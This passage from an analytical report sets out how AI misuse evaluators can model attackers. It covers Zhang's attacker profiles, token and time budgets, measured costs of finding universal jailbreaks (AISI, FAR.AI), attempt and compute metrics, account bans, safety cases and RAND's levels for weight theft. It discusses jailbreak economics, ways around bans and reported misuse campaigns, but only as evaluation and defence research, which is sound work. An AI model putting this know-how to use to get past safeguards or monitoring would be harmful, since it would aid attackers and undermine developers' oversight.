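This person already knows much of what a biology quiz would test, so a model's score on one is a poor guide to how much it would help them. Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps with planning and logistics, with participants who have a doctorate or comparable training rather than second-year undergraduates. The lack of money may matter less than it seems, because F1, the lowest money tier, rules out buying a laboratory but not using a very capable model. In April 2026, Anthropic's consumer subscriptions cost $20 or $100 a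 month, so six months of the more expensive one would cost $600, which is within that tier.

The other profile describes a group of five criminals who want money quickly. They have an informal leader, commercially available hacking tools, rented infrastructure and moderate funds, but know little about their targets. Their profile is [S3, P2, C2, I3, F3, T2]. Zhang would test over several sessions whether a model fills gaps in their knowledge and speeds up their research on targets.

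Both could be described as "moderately capable", yet they need different tests. The profiles also contain mistakes. The text describes the criminals as having "intermediate technical fluency" with AI, which corresponds to S2, but their vector puts them at S3. The vector also puts them at I3, which means they own their infrastructure, but the text says they rent it, and ordinary rented computers belong in I1. The researcher's experience with consumer products fits S1 better than S2.

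### From a profile to test settings

Zhang discusses what each attribute implies for a test but doesn't turn either profile into a full set of numbers. An evaluator could do so for the criminal group as follows, using S3 from the vector and I1 from the description of the infrastructure. The dollar amounts and hours are examples chosen from within the tiers.

The evaluator first has to add the attackers' goal, their access to the model, and their knowledge of its safeguards, which the six attributes leave out. The goal here is quick profit, so a suitable task is an attack on a simulated company network. Suppose the developer plans to release the weights. The group then runs the model on rented machines, where the developer can't monitor or ban them. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, the evaluator assumes that the group knows how the safeguards work.

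The technical tier determines which elicitation methods the team may use. At S3, the team may write its own prompts, connect the model to other software, and build agents that work through many steps. It may not fine-tune the model, which would require S4, but it may download a version that someone else has published with the refusals removed.

Next comes the token budget. Suppose the group has $200,000 and spends a quarter of it on running the model. Zhang reports a price of $3 per million output tokens in April 2026 for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. At that price the group can afford

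$50,000 ÷ $3 per million = 16.7 billion tokens.

This is far more than many evaluations allow. Zhang cites a 2026 AISI finding that models succeeded at more hacking tasks with larger token budgets, and concludes that earlier tests with small budgets underestimated attackers.

The number of attempts follows from the length of each one. If a run uses 100 million tokens, as in AISI's network exercise, it costs $300 and the group can afford 166. That is a cautious estimate, since AISI's runs of that length with GLM-5.2 cost about $46 each. If every run has the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds is

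1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If *p* = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 5% with five attempts, 63% with 100 and 81% with 166. The chance can vary widely within a tier. If the group also spends a quarter of its money on the model at the bottom of F3, it has 41 attempts and a 34% chance. At the top of F3, it has 833 attempts and is almost certain to succeed. The formula probably overstates the benefit of repetition, because real attempts are not fully independent. A model that gets stuck at one obstacle tends to get stuck there again. The formula also assumes that failed attempts don't alert the victim.

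The time tier limits the whole operation, including preparation, to a week. Five people working eight hours a day for five days have a total of 200 hours, which includes any time they spend building tools. Zhang points out that test participants often spend the first part of a test getting used to an unfamiliar environment. Real criminals already know their own equipment, so the evaluator could add a practice day that doesn't count toward the time limit.

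The evaluator also has to decide what help to give in advance. A P2 group knows the basic concepts and can follow instructions, so it should not fail the test because it wasn't given knowledge it would already have. Zhang suggests supplying that knowledge as hints or completed subtasks. Here, the team could get a general explanation of how company networks work, but nothing specific about the target.

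Finally, the participants should resemble the group. Teams of five people who have built software around language models but know only the basics of computer security would be a reasonable match. They should work together and choose their own leader. To measure uplift, similar teams would attempt the same task without the model.

Changing one attribute shows which of these settings depend on it. The table compares the group with a less skilled version and with a more patient one.

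| Setting | Original group (S3, T2) | Less skilled (S2) | More patient (T4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Open weights on rented machines | Same | Same |
| Elicitation | Prompts, published models, custom tools and agents | Prompts, published models, ready-made tools and agents | Same methods, with more time to improve them |
| Token budget | 16.7 billion | Same | Same |
| Attempts | 166 | Same | 166, with time to learn from failures |
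| Session length | One week, 200 working hours | Same | Three months, about 2,600 working hours |
| Help in advance | General background on networks | Same | The same, plus time or materials for study |
| Participants | Five people who have built software around models | Five people who can run a model but haven't built software around one | Same as the original group |

The disagreement between Zhang's text and vector therefore changes what the team may build and who takes part. If custom agents make a large difference, allowing them could decide whether the model passes.

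Extending the time is harder because few evaluators can assign five people to a test for three months before every release, let alone staff enough teams for a comparison. The rest would have to test parts of the attack separately or use an automated agent for some of the work. Over three months, the group might also learn enough to move from P2 to P3. The attributes affect one another, although Zhang treats them as separate. An attacker can use time to gain knowledge and money to buy almost everything else in the table.

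### Other ways to describe an attacker

The tiers for technical sophistication are adapted from STIX, a standard format for sharing information about cyber threats. OASIS (2021), an international standards body, announced the approval of version 2.1 that June. Security analysts use STIX to describe attackers they have observed or suspect, but an evaluator has to describe people who may not have acted yet.

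The OASIS (2025) standard defines seven levels of skill, from "none", for someone who runs tools they don't understand, to "strategic", for state actors who can plant weaknesses in products before customers receive them. It also defines six levels of resources, from an individual to a government. OASIS rates skill and resources separately because a brilliant hacker may have very little money, while someone with minimal skill may have the backing of an organised crime ring. The two are harder to separate near the top of the skill scale, where "innovators" are typically "well-funded professionals working in teams".

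STIX includes ten motivations, which Zhang's scheme lacks. An evaluator would classify the five criminals as "criminal", a type that covers very small or informal groups, with "personal-gain" as their motivation. Their resource level is harder to choose. A "team" is formally organised and long-lasting, while a "contest" is short-lived, may be anonymous, and ends once the participants achieve a single goal. Neither fits five people with an informal leader well. None of the levels has a limit in dollars or days, so an evaluator couldn't derive a token budget from them. STIX also has no separate scale for skill with AI.

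A scheme from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, covers AI skills in more detail but is specific to biology (Rose, Moulange et al., 2024). According to Zhang, it separates individuals from groups and rates each on four abilities: AI research, training large models, customising existing ones, and biological research. A group can therefore rate high on customising models and low on training them, whereas Zhang's single scale puts fine-tuning and training from scratch in the same tier, S4. The distinction between fine-tuning and training matters for an attacker with stolen weights, who may be able to afford only fine-tuning. Zhang also drew on the levels of operational capacity that the research organisation RAND uses, which describe who might steal the weights.

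*FUSE* (Jin, Ru Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes a simpler approach. It is a framework for testing what a model knows about a dangerous subject, how well it resists repeated attempts to get round its safeguards, and how usable its harmful answers are. The stated attacker has general scientific literacy but no expertise in the subject, can question a commercial model repeatedly through its API, and has no laboratory.

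In Zhang's scheme, this attacker would be roughly S1, P1 or P2, and I1. Group size, money and time would be blank. Those gaps affect what the results mean, because a person who has an hour to ask questions may give up where someone with a month would continue.

The attacker in the test is also more capable than the description suggests. Jin and colleagues used questions from benchmarks compiled by experts, and an automated agent that became more persistent when a model refused. They acknowledge this and describe the test as a conservative bound for a non-expert with structured templates. This is a reasonable way to be cautious, but a novice without those templates might get much less from the same model.

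Jin and colleagues tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological subjects and found that models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted misuse. The AI model that graded the answers scored them about 18 to 24 points higher on a 100-point scale than human experts did, so Jin and colleagues use the scores only to rank models.

### Can evaluators rely on the profiles?

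Zhang checked the taxonomy against thirteen published criteria for a good classification and judged that it met them all, but this was a self-assessment in a student project. Zhang did not use the taxonomy in an evaluation, and no published evaluation appears to have validated it.

A first check would be to give several evaluators the same written descriptions and see whether they choose the same tiers. This seems worth doing because three of the twelve tier assignments in the worked examples don't match the accompanying text. If the person who designed the tiers makes such mistakes, other people probably will too. A second check would be to give several teams the same profile and compare the tests they design.

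There is also the question of which profiles to test. Five attributes with five tiers and one with four allow

5^5 × 4 = 12,500

combinations. Many are implausible, such as an institution with more than a hundred members and less than $1,000. Evaluators could still test only a handful of the rest, and the tiers contain no information about how common each kind of attacker is. A profile that describes thousands of people looks the same on the grid as one that describes nobody.

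Researchers who estimate risk in numbers have a way to include this. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) combines four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. In the simplest case, the expected yearly damage is

*R* = *N* × *A* × *p* × *D*.

Suppose 200 groups fit the criminal profile. Each makes 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $250,000. With these invented numbers, the expected loss is $10 million a year. If a model raises the chance of success to 3%, the expected loss rises to $15 million. If it also saves enough time for each group to make 20 attempts a year, the expected loss rises to $30 million.

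*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* calls the increase in the chance of success "efficacy uplift" and the increase in the number of attacks "volume uplift". It adds "target uplift", the ability to attack larger and better-defended victims. A test that counts only successful attempts would measure the rise from 2% to 3% but miss the doubling in attempts. To detect the doubling, the evaluator also has to record how long the teams take with and without the model.

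A model evaluation can't measure the number of attackers or the damage per successful attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the same approach in general form. It starts from a baseline in which attackers make little or no use of AI, then asks experts how much a given test result should change each quantity. It represents their uncertainty as ranges of values and samples from those ranges many times to produce a range for the total risk. Experts can draw on a long record of attacks for common crimes, but they have very few cases of attackers with Aum Shinrikyo's resources, so their estimates of how many such groups exist will be little better than guesses.

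## Attackers who have only API access

An attacker who has only API access can't alter the weights or switch off the developer's filters, but can choose what to ask, how much money and time to spend, and how many accounts to open. They can also use other companies' models, train their own model on the answers, or wait for someone else to publish a way past the safeguards.

Attackers with only API access use a service that the developer controls, so the developer can combine several defences. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that trains its model to refuse harmful requests, checks customers' identities, and runs separate filters on requests and answers. If an account keeps making suspicious requests, the developer suspends it, then bans it, and may report the user to the authorities. The developer also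 pays people who report jailbreaks, which are ways to make a model answer requests it should refuse. Every 24 hours, it retrains the model and the filters on the jailbreaks it has found.

Each measure costs the attacker something different.

| Developer's measure | What it costs the attacker |
|---|---|
| Prices and rate limits | Money and waiting time for each attempt |
| Trained refusals and filters | Time to find a jailbreak, and many failed attempts |
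| Identity checks | Time, money and some risk of exposure for each new account |
| Monitoring and bans | The account, and sometimes the work in progress |
| Reports to the authorities | A risk of arrest |
| Bounties and retraining | A jailbreak that may stop working within days |

Developers can treat some accounts differently from others. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service, which lets a customer train a private version of a model without receiving its weights. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) warns that these services, and interfaces that lack some of the usual safeguards, may introduce weaknesses that are difficult to fix. A threat model that only specifies "API access" is therefore incomplete, because an attacker who can use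 a fine-tuning service has more options than one who can only send prompts.

### Known cases of misuse

Attackers with very different levels of resources have used ordinary accounts. In November 2025, Anthropic reported on a group it calls GTG-1002, which it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group still worked through accounts that Anthropic could monitor and ban. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a few key decisions. The group relied mainly on publicly available hacking tools.

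*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) discusses two cases that required far less. In one, from an OpenAI threat report, people applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models at each step of the recruitment process. In the other, a man detonated a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, leaving one person dead and seven injured. He had asked ChatGPT several questions beforehand, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. In both cases, a filter would have classed many of the individual requests as harmless.

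Reports of more recent attacks often leave out how the attackers used AI. In December 2026, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* in The Straits Times mentioned separate AI-assisted cyberattacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. The article didn't identify the models, so these attacks can't be counted as API misuse.

The cases that developers publish overrepresent careless attackers, who are easier to detect. Suppose 100 careless attackers and 100 careful ones use a service, and the developer detects 60 of the careless ones and 5 of the careful ones. Careless attackers would then make up 92% of the cases in its report, but only half of all the attackers.

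Other biases may instead make threat reports overrepresent well-resourced attackers. A large operation creates more suspicious activity than a person who asks ten questions, and a developer may be more inclined to write about a foreign intelligence service than a petty fraudster. People who move to an open-weight model after a refusal no longer appear in the developer's records. Threat reports are good evidence that a kind of attacker exists, but they can't show how common such attackers are or how much money they usually have.

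### Testing with and without safeguards

Evaluators can test a helpful-only model or the deployed system with its safeguards on. For the same attacker using the same methods, the safeguards can only reduce the chance of success:

*S*(deployed system) ≤ *S*(helpful-only model).

The helpful-only result is therefore an upper bound on what the attacker could get from the deployed system. If the helpful-only model can't do a dangerous task even with good elicitation, the developer doesn't need safeguards to prevent that task. If it can, the developer has to show that the safeguards work.

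This upper bound applies only to the methods that the evaluator tried. In late 2026, AISI tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted attack route. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the safeguards, but it still called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times. Better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the models' performance.

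An ordinary customer might not be able to carry out the same attack for $168, because they would first have to get past the safeguards. The exercise also had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the result isn't an estimate of uplift.

Testing the deployed system shows what an attacker can still obtain despite the safeguards, but only if the evaluator asks suitable questions. Brown and colleagues found that two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of the questions in a leading misuse dataset without refusing. The questions concerned dangerous subjects but mostly didn't break the developers' rules, so they couldn't be used to test safeguards. Other datasets contain openly harmful requests that are too easy, because an attacker could answer most of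 them with a web search or an open-weight model without safeguards.

Brown and colleagues therefore looked for questions that weak unguarded models get wrong, well-guarded models refuse, and capable models without strong safeguards can answer. They generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept 50 on biology, about 1%, along with some on cybersecurity. They measured uplift relative to the share of tasks that a weak unguarded model completes alone. This baseline is more demanding than internet access because it excludes help that anyone could get from a freely available model. An attacker may also combine a guarded model with an unguarded open one, so an evaluator who tests only the guarded model can understate the risk.

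Official testers sometimes get much more access than customers do. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models and the reasoning of its internal monitoring models. It also disabled some safeguards so that AISI could examine others separately. This is a strong version of Kerckhoffs's principle. The extra access should make AISI faster than an equally skilled outsider.

### Expert hours and dollars

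AISI measures safeguards partly by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests. By December 2025, it had found one for every system it had tested. Its report compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier system, using a publicly known weakness. The later system took over seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

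The time varies by subject as well as by system. Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team (the group that plays the attacker), reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that a jailbreak for biological misuse took AISI about 5 hours, and one for other harmful content took 10 minutes. A developer that publishes only its biology result could therefore mislead readers about how well its safeguards work elsewhere.

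AISI's most recent figure in hours is from spring 2026, when its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for hacking with GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that AISI had found major gaps in every leading model it had tested. The security vendor Penligent writes that, according to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected to find similar ones.

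Seven hours of expert work would cost $1,050 at an assumed $150 an hour, which isn't much of an obstacle for an organised group. But a novice can't easily hire such an expert, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar jailbreak alone. Automation may also reduce the expert time needed. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks even in the best-defended systems.

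The person who finds a jailbreak may also share it, so others only have to use it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, rates the effort of finding and using a jailbreak separately in a draft rating system for jailbreaks that help with hacking. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes the system's four scores, each from 0 to 3: how much capability the jailbreak adds, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that takes an expert a month to find but a novice a minute to use would score low on discovery and high on use. The added capability matters most, and the Forum measures it against what other models and tools already offer, so the same jailbreak may score lower in later years.

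The research organisation FAR.AI measured the dollar cost of finding jailbreaks. For *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 designed with expert guidance against each of four leading models, using only publicly documented methods. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

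| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, while AISI reportedly found them in every pre-launch testing round for GPT-5.6. Both results can be true because AISI had specialists who could develop new attacks, while FAR.AI combined known ones. OpenAI may also have improved the safeguards between the tests. The $14,200 figure is a lower bound on the cost of FAR.AI's method, and another method could be cheaper.

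Even for the random attacks, FAR.AI's 1,000 failed tries are good evidence only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such attacks work, not that none do. If a share *q* of them worked, the chance of all 1,000 tries failing would be (1 − *q*)^1000, which is about 5% when *q* is 0.3%.

An attacker can also choose the least protected model. If Grok 4.5 is capable enough for the task, the attacker pays about $58 for a jailbreak, regardless of what one would cost on GPT-5.6 Sol. To know what is available to the attacker, an evaluator has to compare jailbreak costs across all sufficiently capable models. Strong safeguards make the most difference on a model that can do something its competitors can't.

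### Risk-compute curves

Academic tests usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack works within a fixed number of attempts. That number can determine which attack looks more dangerous. In *Fair ASR* (2026), one attack succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls to the model, and another on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, the first succeeded on 91.5% and the second on 96.0%. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes giving an attack less credit for successes that took more steps.

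But two attacks that make the same number of calls may need very different amounts of computation. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, therefore count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Running a model takes roughly

2 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens)

operations. A model with 8 billion weights that processes 300 tokens needs about 4.8 × 10^12 operations, or 4.8 teraFLOPs. The total for an attack includes the model under attack, any other model the attacker uses, and the AI judge that decides whether the attack worked.

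For each limit of λ attempts, they calculate two quantities:

*R*(λ) = the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within λ attempts,

*C*(λ) = the average computation spent per request up to that point.

Plotting *R* against *C* gives a risk-compute curve. One summary of the curve is C@τ ("C at tau"), the least average computation at which the success rate reaches a chosen level τ:

C@τ = the smallest *C*(λ) for which *R*(λ) ≥ τ.

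C@50% is 20 if an attack reaches 50% success after an average of 20 teraFLOPs per request, and infinite if the attack never reaches 50% within the allowed attempts.

The other summary is average efficiency, which also distinguishes between attacks that never reach τ. Ehghaghi and colleagues define it as

AE = (area under the risk-compute curve) ÷ (largest average computation).

As written, this gives the average height of the curve, a number between 0 and 1. The reported values are in risk per teraFLOP, so they appear to have been divided by computation a second time. Either way, a higher value means the attacker gets more successes with little computation.

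The experiments covered ten small models, with up to ten attempts per request. The table compares the least and most compute-intensive of the three attacks, with compute measured in teraFLOPs.

| Model | Cheap attack: success | Cheap attack: C@50% | Expensive attack: success | Expensive attack: C@50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 99% | 8.2 | 99% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 94% | 22.8 | 73% | 399.7 |
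| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 86% | 21.2 | 36% | Not reached |
| The same Qwen3 with extra safety training | 83% | 24.5 | 67% | 189.0 |

The expensive attack cost 20 times as much against the larger Qwen2.5 model, but the cheap attack, which an attacker would choose, cost only 2.8 times as much. Extra safety training made Qwen3 slightly more resistant to the cheap attack and much less resistant to the expensive one. Qwen3's C@50% also varied about fivefold between types of harm.

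Later training can undo earlier gains in resistance. Another model, Tulu 3, was most resistant after an early stage of fine-tuning, when the low-compute attack needed 52.4 teraFLOPs to reach 50% success. After the final stage, the attack needed 25.7 teraFLOPs, and its success rate within ten attempts had risen from 50% to 90%. Average efficiency was also useful for comparing attacks that didn't reach 50%. At the early stage, neither the high-compute attack nor a medium-compute one did, so C@50% was infinite for both, but the medium-compute attack was seven times as efficient.

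These results apply only loosely to attackers who use a commercial API. The compute-intensive attack requires the model's weights. When Ehghaghi and colleagues prepared it on one small model and tried it on a larger one, it succeeded on only 15% of requests, and more computation didn't help. They didn't test leading commercial models or attacks designed for a particular defence.

A 20-fold difference in computation also matters little to an attacker with $1,000, because both attacks are very cheap. A run of the expensive one took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor and covered 200 requests, or about one to three minutes each. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is 3 to 10 cents per request.

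### How many attempts an attacker needs

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure an attacker's effort in attempts instead of computation. Their Budget@τ is the predicted number of attempts per request that an attacker needs to succeed on a share τ of harmful requests. They estimate it from a much smaller test, so evaluators don't have to make thousands of attempts at every request.

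They assume that each request has its own chance of success per attempt, and that these chances vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, α and β. If ASR(*N*) is the success rate within *N* attempts, then for large *N*

1 − ASR(*N*) ≈ *K* × *N*^(−α),

where *K* is a constant that depends on α and β. After measuring the success rate with *n* attempts, the evaluator can estimate

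Budget@τ ≈ *n* × [(1 − ASR(*n*)) ÷ (1 − τ)]^(1/α).

A small α means that the model almost never answers some of the requests, so the success rate rises slowly and the attacker needs more attempts. (Feng and colleagues describe a small α as making the required budget modest, but their own formula implies the opposite.)

An invented example shows why one attempt per request isn't enough to compare two systems. Against both systems, an attacker succeeds on 10% of requests at the first attempt. System A has α = 1 and β = 9, so its requests are fairly similar in difficulty. System B has α = 0.25 and β = 2.25, so a few requests succeed easily and many others almost never do.

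| Attempts per request | Success on system A | Success on system B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 53% | 37% |
| 100 | 92% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 79% |
| Budget@90% | 81 attempts | About 19,000 attempts |

If each attempt costs 2 cents, an attacker needs $1.62 per request for 90% success on system A and about $380 on system B. An evaluator who made only one attempt per request would have rated the systems equally safe. System B still offers little protection against an attacker who needs only a response to one of the requests it answers easily, so the evaluator also has to check which requests those are.

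Feng and colleagues tested their method on 159 harmful requests, two models and three kinds of attack. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 points for a simpler method. In three further checks, they predicted that reaching 95% success would take 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and it actually took 484, 320 and 223.

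The predictions depend on the assumed distribution, which passed a statistical check in nine of twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. They also assume that every request eventually works. If safeguards block 8% of the requests completely, the success rate can't reach 95%, however many attempts the attacker makes. Feng and colleagues provide a version of the formula that allows for this, but a small test can't easily distinguish a request that never works from one that works once in 10,000 attempts.

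### Bans and detection

Neither computation nor the number of attempts reflects what happens when a developer notices the attacker. Suppose each attempt has a chance *s* of success and a chance *d* of getting the account banned, and otherwise nothing happens. The chance that the attacker succeeds before losing the account is

*s* ÷ (*s* + *d*).

With *s* = 1% and *d* = 5%, the attacker has about a 17% chance of succeeding before being banned. Without bans, an attacker who could afford 500 attempts would have a more than 99% chance of success. Extra money for computation hardly helps when accounts are banned, because the attacker will probably lose the account within about twenty attempts.

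The attacker needs more accounts instead. With *m* accounts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − [*d* ÷ (*s* + *d*)]^*m*,

which is 84% for ten accounts. If new accounts are free, the ban is only a nuisance. If each one requires a convincing false identity, ten accounts may cost more than all the computation. A developer can also link accounts that behave alike and ban them together, in which case the formula is too favourable to the attacker.

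Detection also depends on how much of a user's activity the developer examines. Filters that check each request separately can miss a harmful project made up of ordinary-looking questions. Brown and colleagues recommend monitoring an account's requests over time and blocking the account if together they suggest misuse. They found this promising, although an attacker may try to avoid it by changing accounts.

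Banning an attacker is more effective against some attacks than others. A developer can stop the rest of a hacking campaign discovered halfway through, but can't take back a dangerous answer discovered the next day, although they can still alert the authorities. Researchers who count only computation would overlook the value of both responses.

### From effort to an estimate of risk

Clymer and colleagues measure all these obstacles by how much time they add for an attacker, then estimate how much harm that delay prevents. They present the result as a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The attacker they consider has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

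The developer first asks experts to write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team then tries to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each member completes and how long they spend getting past the safeguards. The red team members should be more competent than the novices they represent and have at least the same resources. The developer pays them well for success so that they try as hard as a real attacker would.

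Bans would interrupt this test, so Clymer and colleagues measure their effect separately. The developer lets testers continue, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds a penalty to their time. To set the penalty, another team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the figure to account for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

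The rest of the calculation needs three estimates: the number of attempts at serious harm each year (*a*), the average damage from a success (*D*), and how long people persist before they give up. If *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people persist, the expected yearly damage is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The integral is the average chance of success over people with different amounts of patience. The developer calculates *R* with the safeguarded model and without any model, and the difference is the risk that the model adds. To find the chance of success with safeguards, the developer adds the time spent getting past them. If someone needs time *t* to reach a certain point with a helpful-only model, and the safeguards delay them by *e*, then

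*p*_safeguarded(*t* + *e*) = *p*_helpful-only(*t*).

The following numbers are invented. Suppose 100 people a year make an attempt, and the red team finds that attackers spend a week getting past safeguards for every week of useful help they get from the model. Someone who persists for 12 weeks then gets only as far as someone would in 6 weeks with a helpful-only model.

| How long people persist | Share of people | Chance without the model | Chance with a helpful-only model | Chance with safeguards |
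|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 12 weeks | 30% | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| 30 weeks | 10% | 4% | 15% | 7% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.7 | 3.9 | 1.4 |

The helpful-only model would add 3.2 successes a year, and the safeguarded one would add about 0.7. If each success does $50 million of damage, the safeguards reduce the added risk from $160 million to $36 million a year. A developer that limits added risk to $50 million a year could release the model with these safeguards but not without them. About half of the remaining successes come from the 10% of people who persist for 30 weeks, so the result depends heavily on the estimated number of such people.

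The estimate can suddenly become wrong if someone publishes a universal jailbreak. The developer in the example therefore keeps a red team after release and lets it look for jailbreaks online or buy them, as a real attacker might. Clymer and colleagues also simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because each novice still needed a long time to cause harm. A developer who could repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would act in time.

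Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They make the questionable assumption that the number of attempts stays the same whether or not the AI is available. If a capable assistant encourages more people to try, the true risk is higher than estimated. They also assume that the AI affects risk only by saving time, although it might help a novice with a step they could never have completed alone.

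The argument works best for harms that require weeks of work and many requests. If an attacker can do serious damage within days using only a few answers, a one-month response is too slow and a later ban achieves little. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem.

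## Attackers who steal the weights but have little compute

Stealing a model's weights takes skill, patience and sometimes an accomplice. An attacker who succeeds may still be unable to pay for the expensive hardware needed to run them, so a threat model for stolen weights needs separate limits on the attacker's ability to steal and on their hardware budget.

### What it takes to steal the weights

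*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five levels of operational capacity (OC) for attackers who try to steal weights, based on the people, time and money behind one attempt. It also defines five security levels (SL) that a developer would need to stop them.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Security needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | SL1 |
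| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, or an insider's access | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and help from a state | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public expertise | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

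RAND kept these definitions in 2026. They describe a single operation, so the same intelligence service can make a cheap OC2 attempt on one company and an OC4 attempt on another. The steps between levels are uneven. A team with $100,000 has ten times the OC2 budget and a tenth of the OC3 budget. RAND leaves readers to choose the level that fits best.

RAND based the scale on interviews with 32 experts, who also judged how feasible 38 types of attack would be at each level. They agreed much more about the weaker attackers than about states. RAND warns against judging states by the price of an attack, because states develop tools once and use them many times.

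The security levels are cumulative. SL1 consists of ordinary precautions such as access controls and multifactor login. At SL2, the developer keeps the weights on monitored servers and hires outsiders to test its defences. SL3 is the first level that covers insiders. The developer lets only a few people use the weights, through software that makes copying difficult, and has two independent layers of security. At SL4, the developer isolates the stored weights and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. For SL5, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built facilities with one-way data links.

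RAND defines SL1 to SL4 as security that can "likely" stop the matching operations, or most of them. For SL5 it claims only that a developer could plausibly say so. Even good odds against one operation may not last. If a developer's defences stop 98% of attempts and it faces 20 independent attempts in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98^20 = 33%.

### What theft removes and what the thief still needs

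An attacker who steals a model's weights escapes the developer's filters, monitoring and bans. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic discovered that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", then banned the accounts and reported them. Anthropic could do so only because Claude runs on a system that it oversees, which would not be true of a stolen copy.

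A stolen model still has its trained refusals, but fine-tuning can remove them. It may be easier to misuse than an open-weight model of the same ability. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), stolen weights would pose similar risks to open ones but potentially without any of the mitigations. A developer that plans to publish a model has a reason to leave dangerous material out of its training data, while one that plans to keep the weights private may rely on filters outside the model, which a thief doesn't get.

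The thief also avoids the cost of training, which RAND cites estimates of at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who led the RAND study, adds that the thief benefits from the training data and the improvements in method, because the weights already reflect both.

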